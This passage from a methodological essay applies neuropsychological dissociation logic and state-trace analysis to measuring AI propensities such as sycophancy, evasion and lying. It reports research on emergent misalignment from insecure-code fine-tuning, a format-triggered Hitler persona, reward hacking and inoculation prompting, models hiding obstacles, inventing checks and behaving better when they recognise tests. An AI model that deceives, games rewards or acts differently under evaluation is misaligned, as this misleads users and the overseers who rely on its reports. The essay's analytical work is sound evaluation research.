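These factors describe how people perceive conversations, not how models vary. The design also creates some of the correlation, because the instruction to flatter and agree raised both agreement and obsequiousness. Those two scores correlated at 0.49 across all conversations in the third study, but the published means and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about 0.27 within each kind of chatbot, if both kinds had equal numbers of ratings.

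Replacing the human raters with AI judges may make the factors harder to tell apart. People rated the flattering chatbots only about 0.4 points higher on excitement than the challenging ones, on a five-point scale. Three AI judges put the difference at 1.9 to 2.2 points. The judges may have detected something that people missed, but their excitement ratings may also reflect a general impression of sycophancy.

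### One factor behind many propensities

Scores look much less distinct when the same team tests many propensities in the same way. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) scored 24 models from nine providers on 37 behaviours, including sycophancy and strategic deception. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and a single component accounted for 60.2 percent of the variance, against 7.8 percent for the next. Strategic deception correlated with this component at 0.96, and self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative correlation (−0.11).

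Petrova and Burden conclude that a few well-chosen behaviours might serve as proxies for the rest. But an average correlation of 0.54 means a typical pair of scores shares only about 29 percent of its variance. Noise could be lowering the correlations, since each behaviour had only about 24 scenarios on average. One judge scored everything, though, which tends to raise them. Desai and colleagues found much weaker agreement among safety tests by different creators, so the shared method probably explains part of the general factor. The sample is also small, with fewer models than behaviours.

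### Models from the same family

Two versions of Llama share much of their design and training, so testing both gives less information than testing two unrelated models. In the extreme case, if each provider's models all behaved identically, Petrova and Burden's 24 models would count as only nine independent cases. The confidence interval around a correlation of 0.45 would then run from about −0.31 to 0.86, instead of from 0.06 to 0.72.

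Desai and colleagues allow for this with a cluster bootstrap. They draw whole model families at random, with replacement, keep every model in each chosen family, and recalculate the correlation. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the correlation depends on which families are in the sample. Their 53 models came from 31 families, so the sample was less repetitive than most.

The bootstrap gives a more realistic margin of error but doesn't explain where the correlation comes from. Linguists have a similar problem because related languages inherit features together. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a statistical model that splits each language's features into a family component and an individual one. In its example, two grammatical features were correlated across language families, but there was not enough data to tell whether they were also correlated within families.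 The equivalent for AI would be to check whether, among models from the same company, the more sycophantic ones are also more evasive. Few companies have released enough comparable models for a precise answer.

### When capability drives both scores

Models that score well on one ability benchmark tend to score well on others. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that such dominant factors often stand in for model size. If capability also affects propensity scores, it can make two propensities correlate even when neither influences the other.

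Petrova and Burden compared the general alignment factor with a broad capability index for 19 of their models and found a correlation of 0.72. If two scores each correlated at 0.72 with capability and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 0.52, close to the average of 0.54 between behaviours. But most individual behaviours probably correlate less with capability than the general factor does, so capability is more likely to explain part of the correlation between behaviours than all of it. The relationship with capability also varies between tests. *PropensityBench* reports that general capability is largely unrelated to safety propensity, while in MASK, models trained with more computing power tended to lie more.

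An October 2026 study shows how the comparison can change when researchers look within models. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, gave three models multiple-choice questions in six languages, then pressed them to reconsider without suggesting another answer. They counted a response as true sycophancy only if the model abandoned a correct answer. The averages across languages on their two question sets, TruthfulQA and GlobalMMLU, were:

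| Model | Correct without pressure | Correct answers abandoned under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77% and 80% | 21% and 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% and 65% | 35% and 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% and 50% | 49% and 64% |

Across the three models, higher accuracy was associated with less sycophancy, but within Qwen it was associated with more. On TruthfulQA, Qwen answered 70 percent of questions correctly in English and abandoned 64 percent of those answers. In Japanese, it answered 60 percent correctly and abandoned 10 percent of those answers.

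It is unclear how general this reversal is. Pokharel and Agrawal report positive correlations between accuracy and sycophancy across languages for every model and question set, ranging from 0.62 to 0.83. When recalculated from the rates in their tables, the correlations range from −0.15 to 0.81, and five of the six are positive. Each correlation is based on only six languages. In a further analysis with a mixed-effects model, five of six estimates were again positive, but only one had an interval that excluded zero.

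The study also shows how capability affects a sycophancy score. Llama changed its answer in 65 percent of TruthfulQA trials, but in nearly two thirds of those cases its original answer was wrong. A raw count of changed answers would therefore correlate with any other score that depends on knowledge. This is another reason to check first what the model answers without pressure.

Researchers can also adjust for capability statistically, by predicting each propensity score from a capability measure and correlating the residuals. The capability measure has to come from separate ability tests. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the first principal component of all the scores instead, but in data like Petrova and Burden's, that could also remove a real tendency that several propensities share.

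### Differences between models and processes within one

Even a correlation free of all these problems only describes how the scores vary across models, which may differ from how they change within one model. Faster typists often make fewer mistakes than slower ones, yet each typist makes more mistakes when speeding up. Similarly, sycophancy and evasiveness could rise together across models even if reducing one in a particular model increased the other.

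The scores also don't show what produces them. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their general factor could come from developers applying similar training to many behaviours at once. Different processes can also produce similar outputs. The three modes of sycophancy that Jain and colleagues found hard to distinguish by their text emerged at different stages of processing and relied on different attention circuitry.

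State-trace analysis tests more directly than a comparison of rankings whether one underlying quantity could produce both scores, but it needs measurements under several conditions. To learn whether the two behaviours can change separately in a particular model, researchers must intervene on that model and measure both.

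## Reading a change in one behaviour but not the other

AI companies regularly publish results in which one behaviour changes and another stays the same or changes in the opposite direction. In November 2026, OpenAI released two models and described them in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. These results alone may not show that acting properly and reporting honestly are separate traits.

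A comparison of model versions can't establish that, because versions usually differ in many ways. One change in training may have reduced the improper actions while an unrelated change increased the omissions. The models may also react differently to tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, some of the apparent improvement may not carry over to real work.

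A test's name can also suggest more than its score supports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", but a model can leave out an obstacle without making a false statement. MASK would probably count the same omission as evasion.

A better experiment changes one thing and holds the rest constant. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduces the omissions. The model's weights are the same with and without those instructions, so the instructions must cause the difference. If adding them left the rate of improper actions unchanged, that would be a single dissociation.

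### One quantity behind two behaviours

Even a well-controlled single dissociation may not involve two separate processes. In *Double Dissociation*, Martin Davies (2010) traces this objection to Teuber's work on the temporal lobes. Damage to both lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber pointed out that even if a patient with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, the lobes could serve both abilities, with vision more vulnerable to damage. To address this, he proposed looking for a second patient with the reverse pattern, who can tell things apart by sight but not by touch.

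Teuber was drawing on the work of Karl Lashley, who had described a similar pattern in rats in 1930. Destroying more than 15 percent of the cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but a simpler maze habit survived the loss of as much as 50 percent. A rat with 30 percent damage would therefore fail the complex maze but manage the simpler one, which is no reason to think that rats have separate brain systems for easy and hard mazes. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, where the obvious explanation is that rare words are harder.

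Shallice called such a result a resource artefact, a dissociation that arises because two tasks depend differently on one shared resource. The idea rests on the assumptions that damage to a component reduces the amount of resource available and that having less of it never improves performance. A performance/resource curve, which plots performance against the available resource, can therefore rise or stay level but never fall. Two tasks that use the same component can have quite different curves.

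The same can happen with propensities. Suppose a model's eagerness to please is a single quantity, s. The model praises users' work with probability σ(s + 3) and agrees with their errors with probability σ(s − 1), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. An intervention lowers s from 2 to 0.

| | s = 2 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Praise, σ(s + 3) | 99% | 95% |
| Agreement with errors, σ(s − 1) | 73% | 27% |

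Agreement falls by 46 percentage points and praise by only 4. With 100 transcripts before the intervention and 100 after, the standard error of the change in praise is about 2.3 points, so the change would often not be statistically significant. A researcher could report that the intervention had reduced agreement but not praise, even though s controls both.

The odds of both behaviours, however, fall by the same factor of e², or about 7.4. The odds of praise fall from about 148 to 1 to about 20 to 1, and the odds of agreement from 2.7 to 1 to 0.37 to 1. A researcher who compared changes in log-odds would therefore find no dissociation, but only because the two curves are equally steep. If agreement followed σ(2s − 1) instead, its log-odds would fall twice as far as those of praise, even though s would still be the only thing that had changed.

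Propensities also allow a kind of artefact that Shallice's assumptions exclude. Damage to a brain component should not improve performance, but an increase in some quantity inside a model could make one behaviour more common and another less common. For example, a stronger tendency to appear competent and well behaved might lead a model to take fewer improper actions and also to not report a missing file. OpenAI's two results could therefore have a single cause even though they went in opposite directions.

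### Floor and ceiling effects

Praise barely changed in the example because it started near 100 percent. This is a ceiling effect, where a score is so close to its maximum that it hardly changes when its underlying cause does. A floor effect is the equivalent near the minimum. If a further intervention lowered s from −2 to −4, praise would fall from 73 to 27 percent and agreement only from 5 to 1 percent, so agreement would now look unaffected.

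Floor effects are a particular problem for safety tests, because developers train models to score near zero on them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mixtures of harmless chat and code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and counted the misaligned answers. With ordinary prompts, the rate stayed at or below about 2 percent for every mixture with up to 90 percent insecure code. When they told the model to format its answer as Python code, which resembled the training data, the rate was 31.2 percent for the mixture with 20 percent insecure code and 43.3 percent for the one with 90 percent. A researcher who used only ordinary prompts could easily have concluded that the extra insecure code made no difference.

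The simplest precaution is to choose test conditions in which both behaviours occur at moderate rates before the intervention. If that isn't possible, a confidence interval around the change in the apparently unaffected behaviour at least shows how large an effect the test could have missed.

One change can also be statistically significant and the other not, even when there is little evidence that the two changes differ. Suppose sycophancy and evasiveness both start near 30 percent, and an intervention lowers sycophancy by 14 points and evasiveness by 8. With 100 transcripts per score, each change has a standard error of about 6 points, so only the fall in sycophancy is significant. But the two falls differ by 6 points, with a standard error of about 9 if the errors are independent. The data therefore give little reason to think the intervention affected the behaviours differently.

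Neuropsychologists face the same difficulty when a patient scores just inside the normal range on one task and just outside it on another. Davies cites a proposal by John Crawford and colleagues that a dissociation should also require a significant difference between the patient's two scores. This requirement excludes borderline cases but not resource artefacts. In the example with praise and agreement, the difference between the two changes is far too large to be due to chance, even though one quantity produces both.

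### When training changes many behaviours together

Single dissociations can mislead, so one alternative is to look for behaviours that change together. The best-known case in language models is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour causes much broader misbehaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after training models to write insecure code without warning the user. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the models then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. One interpretation is that the training changes the model's whole persona, which causes all the other misbehaviour.

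If two behaviours change together, that does not prove they have a common cause. Neuropsychologists distrust the same inference about patients who lose two abilities together, because separate components can be close together in the brain. An injury that damages one will usually damage the other, even if they do unrelated jobs.

Fine-tuning can have a similarly broad effect because it alters so many weights. A model may also learn more than one habit from the same training examples. A reply that contains insecure code and no warning both does harm and withholds information, so a model could learn these as two separate habits that both become more common with training. Training can also damage a model more generally, lowering several scores at once. Dubiński and colleagues therefore exclude incoherent answers from some of their analyses.

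Researchers can also look for changes in several traits inside the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits. Researchers compute them the same way as steering vectors, and can automate this from a plain-language description of the trait. According to the book, fine-tuning can cause unwanted changes in behaviour, and persona vectors can be used for monitoring. For example, a developer who trained a model to be less sycophantic could check whether its activations had also shifted along the deception vector.

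Such a check can find a connection that comes only from the geometry of the vectors. Suppose the sycophancy and deception vectors are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.6. If training moves the activations only along the sycophancy vector, by 1 unit, the developer will measure a movement of 0.6 along the deception vector. That doesn't show that the model has become more deceptive, so the developer also has to measure how often it deceives.

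Some details of emergent misalignment are hard to explain by a single persona that grows stronger. When Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the formatting instruction, the average rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code in training. But on some questions, including one in which the user offers to grant the model a wish, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. They trained six models at each of three shares to check that this was not noise, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest rates did not overlap. If more insecure code always strengthened the persona, and a stronger persona made every kind of misaligned answer more likely, the rate should not have fallen on any question. A single persona could still explain the results if the rate of some misaligned answers rises and then falls as the persona strengthens, for example because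 a strongly misaligned model gives a different sort of answer.

### Training one behaviour without the others

Inoculation prompting is meant to teach a model the narrow behaviour without the broader misbehaviour. Models sometimes learn reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. Developers using inoculation prompting state in the training prompts that such hacks are allowed. The training still rewards the hack, but the model no longer has to learn that it is the kind of assistant that breaks rules. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that the method substantially reduced emergent misalignment in a realistic training setup.

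A result of this kind is evidence against the claim that training a model to cheat on tasks must also make it broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues had already found something similar with a control dataset that contained the same insecure code, but in which users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this dataset did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

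Both separations depend partly on how researchers test the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same control dataset and found almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When they added a note that the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned on average. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note, so the note alone did not cause them. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3 percent.

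Inoculated models had similar triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the standing instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models also gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, including one to be direct and honest. The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not. Testing the models only without such instructions would have made the inoculation look more complete than it was.

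How developers produce the training data also matters. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When the researchers repeated that prompt with the standard questions, 11.6 percent of the model's answers were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the wrong training answers itself, and 21.6 percent if Qwen3-32B had written them. Anthropic's models probably learned from their own output and wrote out their reasoning during training, so the results for insecure code may exaggerate how much misalignment would remain.

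The same study has an example that looks like a dissociation but could be explained by a single quantity. It uses 90 training examples in which the model answers personal questions as Hitler would have, such as by naming Wagner as its favourite composer. These examples share an unusual format, and the model adopts the persona only when a prompt uses that format. For inoculation, the researchers added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. They then prompted the models in the unusual format and measured how often they claimed to be Hitler and how often they gave misaligned answers to other questions. The researchers excluded one of the ten inoculated models, which still took on the persona, from the comparison.

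| | Claims to be Hitler | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculated, tested without the instruction | almost never | 6% |
| Not inoculated | 31% | 11% |
| Inoculated, tested with the instruction | nearly 100% | 13% |

Inoculation almost eliminated the claims to be Hitler but only roughly halved the misaligned answers. Restoring the instruction made nearly every model claim to be Hitler but had a much smaller effect on the misaligned answers. Yet both rates rise in the same order across the table's rows. The strength of the persona could therefore explain both, if claims to be Hitler rise steeply with it and misaligned answers rise gradually. Two separate processes could also produce these figures, so the table doesn't show which explanation is correct.

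### What a single dissociation can rule out

A single dissociation is much more informative when a theory predicts that it should not happen. According to the dominant theory of memory in the 1960s, information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, so long-term memory needed everything that short-term memory needed, and more. After brain surgery, a patient known as HM could not form new long-term memories but could still repeat six digits. The theory could explain this as the loss of something that only long-term memory needed.

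The theory also predicted that anyone with badly damaged short-term memory would have trouble forming long-term memories. But Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice studied a patient, KF, who learned pairs of words normally even though, after a severe head injury, he could recall only the first of two digits. Learning word pairs could still need less short-term memory than repeating digits does, but KF had so little left that this explanation is hard to believe.

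The reading errors of another patient, GR, were evidence against the theory that readers must convert a written word into sound before they can understand it. He read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". His answers were related in meaning to the written words, although he could not work out how those words sounded. This made a direct route from print to meaning more likely.

The same reasoning can test a theory about a language model. In the subtraction example, the model may agree that 18 − 12 is 5 and falsely claim to have checked this on a calculator. Suppose the theory is that the model invents such checks only to support an answer it has adopted to please the user. The invented checks would then depend on agreement, but not vice versa. An intervention that stops the invented checks and leaves agreement unchanged fits this theory, as HM's case fitted the old theory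 of memory. If an intervention instead stops the agreement, so that the model correctly answers 6 but still claims to have used a calculator, the theory is wrong or at least incomplete.

This argument assumes that the intervention has not created a new reason for the behaviour. Neuropsychologists similarly assume that brain damage can remove or impair components of the mind but cannot add new ones, an assumption Max Coltheart calls subtractivity. This kind of assumption is less safe for fine-tuning, which can add new behaviour. For example, training that rewards correct answers with convincing explanations might stop the model from agreeing and also teach it to invent calculator checks. The invented checks would then have a new cause, and the proposal could still be right about the original model.

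Even a resource artefact can show that testing one behaviour is not enough to monitor another. In the example with a single quantity s, a developer who tests only for agreement will see the rate fall from 73 to 27 percent and may think that the model's tendency to please people has largely gone, even though the model still praises their work 95 percent of the time.

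## Testing for a double dissociation

The memory patients HM and KF form a double dissociation, because HM had impaired long-term memory but normal short-term memory, and KF had the reverse. A difference in difficulty could explain either patient alone, but not both. If HM failed at forming long-term memories because that is the harder task, KF should have failed at it too.

According to Davies, Shallice told Warrington that KF's case was "theoretically impossible" when she first described it to him. Evidence from the two patients shifted support towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store that people use to repeat digits.

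Under Teuber's 1955 definition, one patient performs normally on Task I and poorly on Task II, and a second patient, with damage in a different place, does the reverse. HM had lost parts of both medial temporal lobes and KF had damage to the left parietal area, so they meet this definition. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped the location condition because they wanted to identify components of the mind rather than regions of the brain. Teuber thought "conclusive proof" required a double dissociation. Lawrence Weiskrantz objected in 1968 that a double dissociation does not logically imply separate functions, though he later defended the inference as a useful pragmatic argument.

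With language models, researchers can use two copies of one model in place of the two patients and intervene on each copy differently. Neuropsychologists have to assume that HM's and KF's memories were organised in the same way before their injuries, but two copies of a model start out identical. Researchers can also test the unaltered model and apply both interventions to a third copy.

### Comparing tasks or comparing cases

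Suppose two cases have these scores:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 95 | 75 |
| Case B | 20 | 45 |

Davies uses the label DD1 for the pattern in which A does better on Task I than on Task II, and B does better on Task II than on Task I. Shallice showed that a single resource can produce this pattern, even though it looks like a double dissociation. Suppose A has 75 percent of the resource left and B has 45 percent. The score on Task II equals the percentage left, so A scores 75 and B scores 45. The score on Task I drops only slightly under mild damage but steeply under heavier damage, so A scores 95 and B scores 20. Both scores rise with the resource, and A beats B on both tasks because A has more of it.

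In the pattern that Davies labels DD2, each case beats the other on a different task. If B scored 85 on Task II instead of 45, A would beat B on Task I and B would beat A on Task II. A single resource cannot produce this pattern if both performance curves are non-decreasing, which means that they never fall as the resource increases. With such curves, A can score higher on Task I only if it has more of the resource than B, and B can score higher on Task II only if it has more than A, so both cannot happen together.

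Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, prove the converse, that if no two conditions cross over in this way, one quantity with non-decreasing curves can always reproduce the scores. They use the sum of the two scores as that quantity. In the table, the sum is 170 for A and 65 for B, and both scores are higher at the higher sum.

Teuber's requirement that each patient be normal on one task does not quite guarantee DD2, because two patients on either side of the line between normal and impaired may differ only by chance. Researchers therefore have to compare the two patients directly on each task. For a language model, this means comparing the two altered copies with each other as well as with the original.

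### When one quantity moves two behaviours in opposite directions

The proof assumes that having more of the resource never lowers a score. That is reasonable for memory tests but not for propensities. Suppose that a model's general caution makes it more evasive and also makes it less likely to lie when it does answer. One intervention increases caution and another reduces it:

| | Evasive replies | Lies as a share of substantive answers |
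|---|---|---|
| More caution | 60% | 10% |
| Less caution | 20% | 40% |

One copy is more evasive and the other lies more, which is the DD2 pattern, yet the two copies differ only in caution. The pattern also depends on an arbitrary choice to count lies rather than honest answers. If the second column showed honest answers, the figures would be 90 and 60 percent. The more cautious copy would then be higher in both columns, and the double dissociation would disappear. Neuropsychologists rarely face this choice because a higher score on either task means better performance.

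In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij set out which patterns of results rule out which kinds of model. A crossover alone rules out a single process only if strengthening that process would move both scores in the same direction. If the directions are unknown, researchers need a third condition.

### Reversed association

In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) proposed looking for a "reversed association", which is any relation between two scores that is not monotonic. In a monotonic relation, one score always rises with the other or always falls as the other rises. In a reversed association, the scores move together between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair.

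Suppose a model has these rates in three conditions:

| Condition | Evasiveness | Lying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% |

Evasiveness rises from condition 1 to 2 and again from 2 to 3, while lying rises from 20 to 50 percent and then falls to 30. If a single quantity controlled both rates, and evasiveness always rose or always fell as that quantity increased, the quantity would have to change in the same direction at both steps. Lying changes direction between the two steps, so no single quantity can explain all three conditions if both behaviours depend on it monotonically.

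An ordinary double dissociation may not include a reversed association, even when researchers also test the original model. In the subtraction example, suppose the model agrees with the user's wrong answer 40 percent of the time and dodges 40 percent of the time. One intervention reduces agreement to 10 percent and leaves dodging at 40. Another reduces dodging to 10 percent and leaves agreement at 40. The model's readiness to commit to an answer could explain both results, even though they seem to form a perfect double dissociation. The first intervention might reduce agreement by lowering this readiness, and the second might reduce dodging by raising it. Each rate would also have to stay level over the range of readiness in which the other changes, which would be a convenient coincidence but is possible.

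Applying both interventions to the same copy would test this explanation. If they push one quantity in opposite directions, their effects should tend to cancel, leaving both rates closer to 40 percent. If both rates instead fall to 10 percent, the results include a reversed association, because agreement and dodging both fall between the original model and the copy with both interventions, but between the two copies with one intervention each, one rate rises as the other falls. No single quantity with monotonic effects on both rates can produce all four results.

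A single quantity can still produce a reversed association if its effect on one behaviour is not monotonic. The experiments with insecure code may be an example, since the rate of misaligned answers to some questions peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. Two processes that depend on each other can also produce the pattern. Kadlec and van Rooij imagine a task score equal to p + q, where q is another process that falls as p rises, with q = −p². The score is then p − p², which is 0 when p is 0, 0.25 when p is 0.5, and 0 again when p is 1. If a second score equals p, the two scores form a reversed association although p determines both. This example shows that a reversed association does not require functionally independent processes, as Dunn and Kirsner had argued it does.

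Something similar could easily happen in a language model. A stronger intervention might strengthen the model's tendency to agree and also make its replies less coherent. Agreement would then rise at first and fall once many of the replies no longer made sense.

### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis extends the same reasoning to any number of conditions. It plots each condition as a point, with one score on each axis. If one quantity controls both scores and affects each monotonically, all the points lie on a curve that only rises or only falls, apart from noise.

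The shapes of the two curves do not matter, which is an advantage over comparing percentage points or log-odds. In the earlier example with praise and agreement, the two rates changed by very different amounts, but plotting one against the other gives a single rising curve. This correctly suggests that one quantity is enough to explain both rates.

With noisy data, some points will be out of order by chance. The usual test finds the monotonic pattern that best fits the data, then simulates many experiments in which that pattern is true. If the simulated data rarely fit a monotonic pattern as badly as the real data do, the researcher rejects the single-quantity explanation.

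Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied this test to experiments that prominent researchers had cited as evidence for two kinds of mental process. In one experiment, people judged whether arguments were logically valid, with or without time pressure. Under time pressure, their judgements depended more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on whether the argument was valid, which seemed to support a distinction between fast intuition and slow reflection. But when Stephens and colleagues plotted the results with time pressure against those without it, the four kinds of argument lay very close to a single rising curve, so one quantity, such as how strong an argument seems, could explain the results for all four.

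They also reanalysed experiments in which people learned to sort images into categories. Some categories follow a rule that is easy to put into words, such as separating wide bars from narrow ones. Others depend on a combination of width and angle that is hard to describe. According to a theory called COVIS, people learn the two types of category with different systems.

| Published results | Tests | Significant evidence against a single quantity |
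|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, if missing standard deviations were 0.10 | 16 | 6 |
| Reasoning, if they were 0.20 or 0.30 | 16 | 0 |
| Category learning, all datasets | 63 | 10 |
| Category learning, reported double dissociations only | 13 | 1 |

Most of the reasoning papers did not report standard deviations, so Stephens and colleagues had to assume values, and considered 0.10 optimistic. The one double dissociation in category learning that passed came from a study of performance pressure. Some participants were told that they and a partner would receive a bonus only if they did well enough. This pressure improved their learning of categories that are hard to describe and impaired their learning of rule-based ones.

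F. Gregory Ashby, who helped develop COVIS, replied in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied* (Ashby, 2019) that a monotonic plot is no evidence for a single system, because models with any number of varying quantities can produce such a plot. Stephens and colleagues had acknowledged that their results did not prove that one process was enough, and that some experiments may have had too few conditions to detect a second. But their word "disappearing" is misleading for single dissociations, which made up 50 of the 63 category-learning datasets. In a perfect single dissociation, one score changes and the other stays level. Ashby and Bamber's proof shows that one quantity can always explain this pattern, so the test would probably have found no evidence of a second system in most of these datasets even if COVIS were correct.

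Ashby also argues that the experiments should be judged together. One coin toss is little evidence of whether the coin is fair, but 63 heads in a row would be strong evidence that it is biased. This argument has some merit because COVIS predicted many of the dissociations in advance. However, it works only if those results would be less likely if a single quantity produced them. If a difference in difficulty predicts the same result in each experiment, repeating the experiment 63 times does not help decide between the two explanations.

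A state-trace plot can also hide a quantity that varies. Ashby and Bamber describe a cannon whose crew changes both the amount of gunpowder and the angle of the barrel. The ball's maximum height and its time in the air depend only on its initial vertical speed. If t is the time in the air and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the maximum height is gt²/8, so all the shots lie on one curve when height is plotted against time. When horizontal distance is plotted against time instead, the points spread out over an area, which shows that a second quantity varies. But neither plot shows how many processes there are, because someone could count the flight as a single process that follows Newton's laws or count horizontal and vertical motion separately.

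If an intervention raises both sycophancy and evasiveness from 20 to 80 percent, one underlying quantity could explain the result, whether or not there is a second. A better test is to adjust the strengths of two interventions until they produce the same rate of sycophancy, and then compare evasiveness. If a single quantity controls both behaviours, and sycophancy always rises with it, then equal sycophancy implies that the quantity is equal, and so is evasiveness. A clear difference in evasiveness would rule out that explanation, even if evasiveness rises and then falls as the quantity increases.

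### Testing whether two changes differ

Establishing DD2 requires both differences between the altered copies to be larger than chance would explain. Researchers don't need to correct for running two tests, because both must succeed, but they must correct if they tried many interventions and reported the best pair. Twenty interventions give 190 pairs, and some will probably cross over by chance. The simplest solution is to choose a pair using one set of transcripts and test it on another.

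Showing that one intervention affected two behaviours unequally requires a different comparison. Neuropsychologists often compare a single patient with a small group of healthy people. Davies cites a 1998 method by John Crawford, David Howell and Paul Garthwaite that compares the difference between the patient's two scores with the same difference in the healthy group. Crawford and Garthwaite improved it in 2005 with their Revised Standardized Difference Test.

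The equivalent of the healthy group could be copies of the model that researchers have fine-tuned on neutral examples, since any fine-tuning may move the scores a little. Suppose there are ten such copies. Their sycophancy and evasiveness scores each have a standard deviation of 5 points and correlate at 0.6. The standard deviation of the difference between the scores is then

√(5² + 5² − 2 × 0.6 × 5 × 5) ≈ 4.5 points.

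This rises to about 4.7 after multiplying by √(1 + 1/10) to allow for uncertainty in the average of the ten copies. If the altered model's difference is 12 points away from that average, then t = 12/4.7 ≈ 2.6, which exceeds the threshold of 2.26 for significance at the 5 percent level. If the two scores had been uncorrelated, the same 12 points would have given t ≈ 1.6, which is not significant.

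A dissociation is more surprising between scores that usually go together. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) examined 157 patients whose scores for naming objects and naming actions correlated at 0.84. If the abilities had been independent, about 79 patients would have been above average on one and below average on the other, but only 20 were. Even those 20 are weak evidence of separate abilities, because two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.84 would produce about 29 such cases.

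Bates and colleagues suggest drawing an ellipse around the usual combinations of scores and examining the cases outside it. A patient can fall outside the ellipse with two scores close to average, or inside it with two extreme scores. At a correlation of 0.84, for example, a patient who scores one standard deviation above average on the first test should score about 0.84 standard deviations above average on the second. An exactly average second score would be below the predicted score by about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the prediction error.

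Bates and colleagues point out that noise is easier to mistake for a dissociation when a correlation is low only because the tests are unreliable. A researcher who tests each model propensity with a few transcripts could therefore find many apparent dissociations that would disappear on retesting.

### Repeated prompts and training runs

These calculations go wrong if they treat related replies as independent. Suppose a researcher collects ten replies to each of ten prompts, and replies to the same prompt correlate at 0.3. The 100 replies then carry about as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 27 independent ones, and the standard error of a 30 percent rate is about 8.8 percentage points instead of 4.6. Changing the random seed, the number that determines which words the model samples, only produces more replies to the same prompts.

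Using the same prompts before and after an intervention is still a good idea because it removes some noise. With 100 prompts and one reply to each, the standard error of a change in a rate near 30 percent is about 6.5 percentage points if the two sets of replies are independent, and about 4.6 if they correlate at 0.5.

When both behaviours are measured with the same prompts, an unusually provocative prompt may increase both sycophancy and evasiveness, which makes the two scores' errors correlate. Sadil, Cowell and Huber (2019), in *A hierarchical Bayesian state trace analysis for assessing monotonicity*, warn that this kind of dependence can bias a state-trace analysis that ignores it, and they present a statistical model that accounts for it. A simpler precaution is a cluster bootstrap like the one Desai and colleagues used, but resampling whole prompts instead of model families. Each resampled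 prompt keeps all its replies, from every condition and for both behaviours.

Averaging can also make one quantity look like two. Stephens and colleagues describe a category-learning experiment whose average results seemed to require two quantities. Later analysis showed that the experiment had mixed people who learned well with people who did not, and one quantity was enough to explain the results once researchers separated the groups. Averaging over mathematical questions and requests for personal advice could mislead in the same way, so different kinds of prompt are worth plotting separately.

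A claim about a fine-tuning method needs several training runs, because a second run with the same data and a different seed might produce a model that behaves differently. Thousands of transcripts from one fine-tuned model can show precisely how that model behaves, but not how much behaviour varies between runs. The standard error should reflect that variation.

### Showing that a cross-effect is absent

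DD2 and reversed association depend only on differences, so researchers can establish them without proving that anything stayed the same. The claim that two behaviours can be changed separately is harder to establish because it requires evidence that reducing sycophancy does not change evasiveness. A non-significant change in evasiveness is not sufficient evidence of this.

Suppose an intervention against sycophancy raises evasiveness by 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −3 to 7. The change is not significant, but the data are compatible with a rise of 7 points, so they do not establish that the effect on evasiveness is smaller than 3 points in either direction.

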